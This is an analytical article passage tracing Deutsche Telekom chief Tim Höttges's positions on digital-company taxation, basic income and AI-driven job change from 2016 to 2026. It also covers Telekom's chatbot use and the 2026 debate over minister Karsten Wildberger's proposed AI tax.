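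Höttges also complained about the large digital companies. In the first part of the undated *Handelsblatt* interview on Deutsche Telekom's website, he said Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon were together worth about 1.6 trillion euros, compared with about 1 trillion for the 30 companies in Germany's main share index. He doubted that a new, independent business could still emerge beside them, since "whatever promises success elsewhere just gets bought up". He also thought the rules were unequal. He said Facebook got European permission to buy WhatsApp in less than a month, while a telecoms company waited a year and a half to be allowed to take over a mobile operator. He didn't object to the WhatsApp purchase but said he was "for equal conditions".

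Equal conditions in that sense mean loosening the rules for Telekom at least as much as tightening them for Google. In the same interview Höttges defended Uber against German restrictions and sided with Silicon Valley on openness to innovation, so he wasn't simply hostile to his American rivals.

Whether Telekom would have to pay the tax depends on the wording. A tax on "big internet firms" would probably exclude it, because most people would call it a network operator. The EU plan would also tax little of its business, since phone and broadband contracts are not on the list of taxed services. The Greens' motion included cloud infrastructure, which Telekom sells. Telekom's worldwide revenue is far above that motion's threshold, so it would have owed the tax on its cloud business if its German revenue from the listed services was at least 50 million euros a year. Under the *Handelsblatt* version,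 it would pay tax on all its taxable profits.

That last version is hard to explain as lobbying, because Höttges was calling for the redistribution of profits like his own company's. The narrow version does suit Telekom, which is a good reason to ask who defined "internet firms" and why they defined the term that way. Telekom's interest doesn't make the argument for taxing those firms wrong, however. Trautvetter and the Fair Tax Foundation, who do not sell network access, also think these companies pay too little.

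## What has Höttges said about AI, jobs and the sharing of gains since 2017?

Höttges still praises new technology and wants its gains to reach everybody, but his reported statements since 2017 mention neither a basic income nor a tax on digital companies. He is not known to have repeated or withdrawn the proposal after the *Handelsblatt* interview of December 2016. Others continued to cite him for a while. *Utopie mit Sprengkraft* (Blaschke 2017), published in *Blätter* in November 2017, lists him among the supporters of a basic income but cites no new remark.

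### From 2018 to 2025

In January 2018 Höttges spoke at DLD, a technology conference in Munich. According to DLD's summary, *Light Speed Is Not Fast Enough*, he called for optimism and described European politicians as "world champions of observation". Most of the speech was about the 5G mobile network. He conceded that America and China had won the contest for consumer platforms, whose winners he had wanted to tax in 2015, but thought Europe could still compete with them and make a lot of money in digital services for businesses. The summary does not mention basic income, a digital tax or job losses, though it is only a few paragraphs long.

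Höttges made his first podcast appearance in February 2020, which the technology blog Basic Thinking summarised. He asked why Europe was not good at digitalization, and said Telekom would digitalize every process it could. He put staff approval of this strategy at over 80 percent. The summary mentions employee training but, again, does not mention job losses, a basic income or a digital tax.

Two summaries cover only a little of what a chief executive says in eight years. Höttges also spoke elsewhere, for example at the Übersee-Club in Hamburg in May 2025. His silence was an unreliable sign of his views even in 2016, when he left basic income out of his essay on digital responsibility but defended it in December after an interviewer asked about it. He may have dropped the idea since then, or he may still hold it and nobody has asked.

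### The position in September 2026

Deutsche Telekom held its technology event, Digital X, in Cologne on 8 September 2026. The company reported that Höttges warned there of a "skepticism bubble" around AI. He also called for digital sovereignty, by which he meant control over data, processes and the use of technologies.

The company's account doesn't show Höttges connecting either subject to the welfare state, but another speaker did. Richard David Precht, a philosopher who has long argued for a basic income, said that if machines took over more human abilities, Germany would have to rethink social security and how it pays for it. Deutsche Telekom's *Medienbriefing KI & Ethik* quotes him calling for a debate without forbidden thoughts and for businesses to press for change. Höttges had himself pressed for change ten years earlier, but the briefing doesn't include a reply from him to Precht.

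Höttges said more in an interview with the news agency dpa, published on 20 September. *Telekom-Chef*, in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, carries the text. Höttges called himself the greatest optimist about AI and called AI the greatest gift humanity had received in his lifetime. He said Germany could use it to fill gaps in skills such as software development and to make its economy much more productive.

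He said he could understand people's fears for their jobs, but he thought the upheaval was unavoidable, and he told companies to ask whether refusing to take part would leave them better or worse off. He expected some routine work to shrink and other jobs to arise. He also said Germany would have fewer workers and more pensioners, and some companies were already struggling to find skilled staff, so the country needed AI to keep its services running.

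Höttges also warned against naivety. He said the benefits had to reach the broad population, and that it would be wrong if "only a few tech companies" profited or if consumers were manipulated. He wanted clear rules and said AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would have to obey the law. "We have to democratise AI and domesticate it to some extent," he said.

These remedies address only part of the problem he described. A rule can stop a company from manipulating its customers, but it doesn't replace the income of a bookkeeper who has lost their job. "Democratise" could mean giving everyone access to good AI tools, which would help the bookkeeper draft applications or start a business, or sharing the profits. Höttges didn't explain which he meant in the published text.

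There are ways to share profits without a basic income. Blaschke describes a 1982 suggestion by the economist Wassily Leontief, who expected machines to replace mental as well as physical work. Leontief wanted to shorten working hours and top up the reduced wages with profits from shares in the machines. Blaschke objects that this could divide workers into a well-paid group with shares and a group with neither shares nor secure work. The bookkeeper would be in the second group, unless the state also gave shares to people without jobs.

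### What changed after 2016

| Subject | 2015 and 2016 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Digitalization is "the greatest gift" | AI is the greatest gift of his lifetime |
| Jobs | Many kinds of job at risk, new kinds appearing, more project work with gaps in between | Routine work shrinks, other jobs arise |
| Ageing | Not a reported theme | An ageing Germany needs AI to keep services running |
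| Large technology companies | Worryingly big, and buying up promising rivals | Must not be the only ones to profit |
| Regulation | Remove unnecessary rules, equal conditions for all | Clear rules for the use of AI |
| Help for displaced people | Basic income as a possible answer | None named |
| Source of the money | A tax on profits | None named |

Höttges had said much of what is in the 2026 interview before, and had even used the word "gift". He told *Handelsblatt* in about 2016 that digitalization would happen "whether we like it or not". Borrowing from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, he also said then, in the interview on Deutsche Telekom's website, that a new technology first leaves people numb and afraid, and that they later come to terms with it and take advantage of it. The "skepticism bubble" would be the first of these stages. He was already worried about manipulation in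 that interview.

His tone on regulation has changed a little, and he now talks about rules as part of the answer. Defending Uber in 2016, he said he could not "domesticate business ideas by first of all banning them". By 2026 he was saying that AI needed to be domesticated. The two remarks are compatible, since one can tame a technology without banning it, and even in 2016 he wanted global online companies to follow European law.

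The argument from ageing is new for Höttges, and it brings his position close to that of Sattelberger, who used it against basic income enthusiasts in 2017. When workers are scarce, displacement is less frightening because employers compete for the people that software replaces.

Apart from the proposal itself, the largest omission from Höttges's statements since 2017 is the time people spend between jobs, which was his main reason for proposing a basic income in December 2016. Even if other jobs arise, as he forecasts, people could still be without a wage while they retrain.

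### AI inside Telekom

Telekom's own use of AI shows what can happen to routine work. When he presented the results for the first quarter of 2026, Höttges said that the company's chatbot resolved 56 percent of all customer enquiries on first contact, without a human. According to TelecomTV's *DT CEO* (2026), he also said that new software used to take three months or more to reach the market and now took four weeks, or 24 hours in some cases. He said that AI wrote 95 percent of the code in the 24-hour cases.

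These are Höttges's own figures, from a presentation meant to impress investors, and TelecomTV's account of it includes no number for jobs. The 56 percent isn't enough to work out that number either. A chatbot tends to take the easy questions, so it may save a smaller share of the work. Suppose 100 customers get in touch, and an employee would need four minutes for each of the 56 easy cases and ten minutes for each of the other 44. By handling the easy cases, the chatbot saves 224 of 664 minutes, or about a third of the work. Telekom could use the saving to employ fewer people, answer the hard cases better, or avoid replacing staff who retire.

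Telekom's total workforce shrank by about 11 percent between 2015 and April 2025. The decline can't be attributed to AI, because the company bought and sold whole businesses in those years, including the American operator Sprint, and chatbots as capable as today's are recent. The decline is still consistent with the job losses at Telekom that, according to BIEN, Höttges expected in 2016.

Telekom and its works council agreed on a manifesto for AI in 2023. According to the press briefing from Digital X, AI may make suggestions in personnel matters but a human should decide, and the manifesto rules out certain ways of monitoring behaviour and performance. These rules protect employees from being managed by software but don't guarantee their jobs.

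In May 2026 Höttges told investors that higher productivity would make Telekom more competitive and free up money to invest in infrastructure. Customers may benefit through better networks, and shareholders through higher profits. He also said that the AI chips in Telekom's new Munich data centre were fully in use and that the company was thinking about doubling the site. His wish that a few technology companies should not keep all the gains from AI therefore suits Telekom commercially, as his tax proposal did in its narrow form. If German firms rent computing power from Telekom instead of an American cloud company, more companies share in the profits, but this does not help people who have lost their jobs.

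### Wildberger and the word "unconditional"

Höttges's idea came back into German politics in 2026 through Karsten Wildberger, the CDU digital minister, who had also run large companies. In March he said that an unconditional basic income could become part of the solution to the upheaval AI would cause in the labour market. He discussed the subject again in a *Tagesspiegel* interview published on 13 October, which Unternehmen-Heute summarises in *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*.

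Wildberger told the paper he would no longer use the term "unconditional basic income", because it was burdened, but would still take another close look at the concept. His position is ambiguous, because he objected to the phrase's reputation but did not, in the summary, call for a means test or a duty to work. Siemens had been clearer about Kaeser's position in 2016.

On jobs, Wildberger was slightly less confident than Höttges had been in September. He expected more employment in the long run, though in different occupations, and said that companies growing with AI were currently adding jobs, but he would not guarantee that this would continue.

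Wildberger wanted growth and taxes on the AI business to pay for the change. "We must tax the extremely high revenue from this technology," he said. The tax was meant to fund retraining and rebuild the labour market, for instance by moving people into skilled trades or care work. The interview covered both parts of Höttges's old proposal, a basic income and a tax on digital firms, but Wildberger did not propose using the tax to fund a basic income. He added that the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed that Germany needed growth first to have the money.

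*Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* (Cornelißen, 2026), a commentary on a German website about AI, describes how Wildberger backed away from the tax in less than a day. On 13 October he told the broadcasters RTL and ntv that he wanted growth through AI and was not talking about new taxes, though he didn't rule out taxing AI later. He then told a meeting of employers that "we have enough taxes" and complained that the debate had cut his statement short. He never gave a rate, a tax base or a timetable.

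Cornelißen thought Wildberger had asked the right question but that a tax on AI revenue was the wrong answer. Cornelißen argued that AI revenue would be hard to define, because almost every piece of software will contain a model within a few years. The tax would also fall on European developers such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which Wildberger had praised in the same interview. Cornelißen would start instead with social contributions, which in 2026 come to about 42 percent of gross wages, split roughly equally between employer and employee. Companies pay none on software, so a company that automates a job saves the contributions as well as the wage.

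The proposed alternative is a levy on a company's value added, meaning its wages plus its profits. Suppose two companies each add 10 million euros in value. One pays 8 million in wages and keeps 2 million as profit, and the other does the reverse. With an employer's contribution of 21 percent of wages, the first pays 1.68 million and the second 0.42 million. A flat levy of 10.5 percent on wages and profits together would raise the same total, but each company would pay 1.05 million. Cornelißen goes further and would charge a higher rate where profits are large relative to wages, with deductions for retraining. Exemptions would not depend on the number of employees, because a law firm could then escape the levy by automating and shrinking from 60 people to 20.

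This is closer than Wildberger's tax on AI revenue to Höttges's *Handelsblatt* version, which would have taxed corporate profits in general. The Social Democrats' parliamentary group had moved in the same direction in September 2026. According to Cornelißen, its paper warned that the state could lose wage tax revenue if machines took over more tasks, and called for other kinds of income and value creation to help fund the welfare state. The paper did not specify an instrument or a rate.

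By November the minister was again talking mostly about growth. Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, reported that he divided people at the government's digital summit into a "Team Yes" and a "Team No" on AI, and that civil society groups were either not invited or spoke at side events. He sounded a little more worried on 1 December, when he said AI could make it harder for young people to start a career and called this a task for a generation (Rhein-Zeitung, *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI*, 2026).

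Höttges does not appear in these reports, and he is not known to have responded publicly to Wildberger. He did not mention basic income in his dpa interview, but he gave that interview three weeks before the dispute began, so he was not avoiding the dispute.
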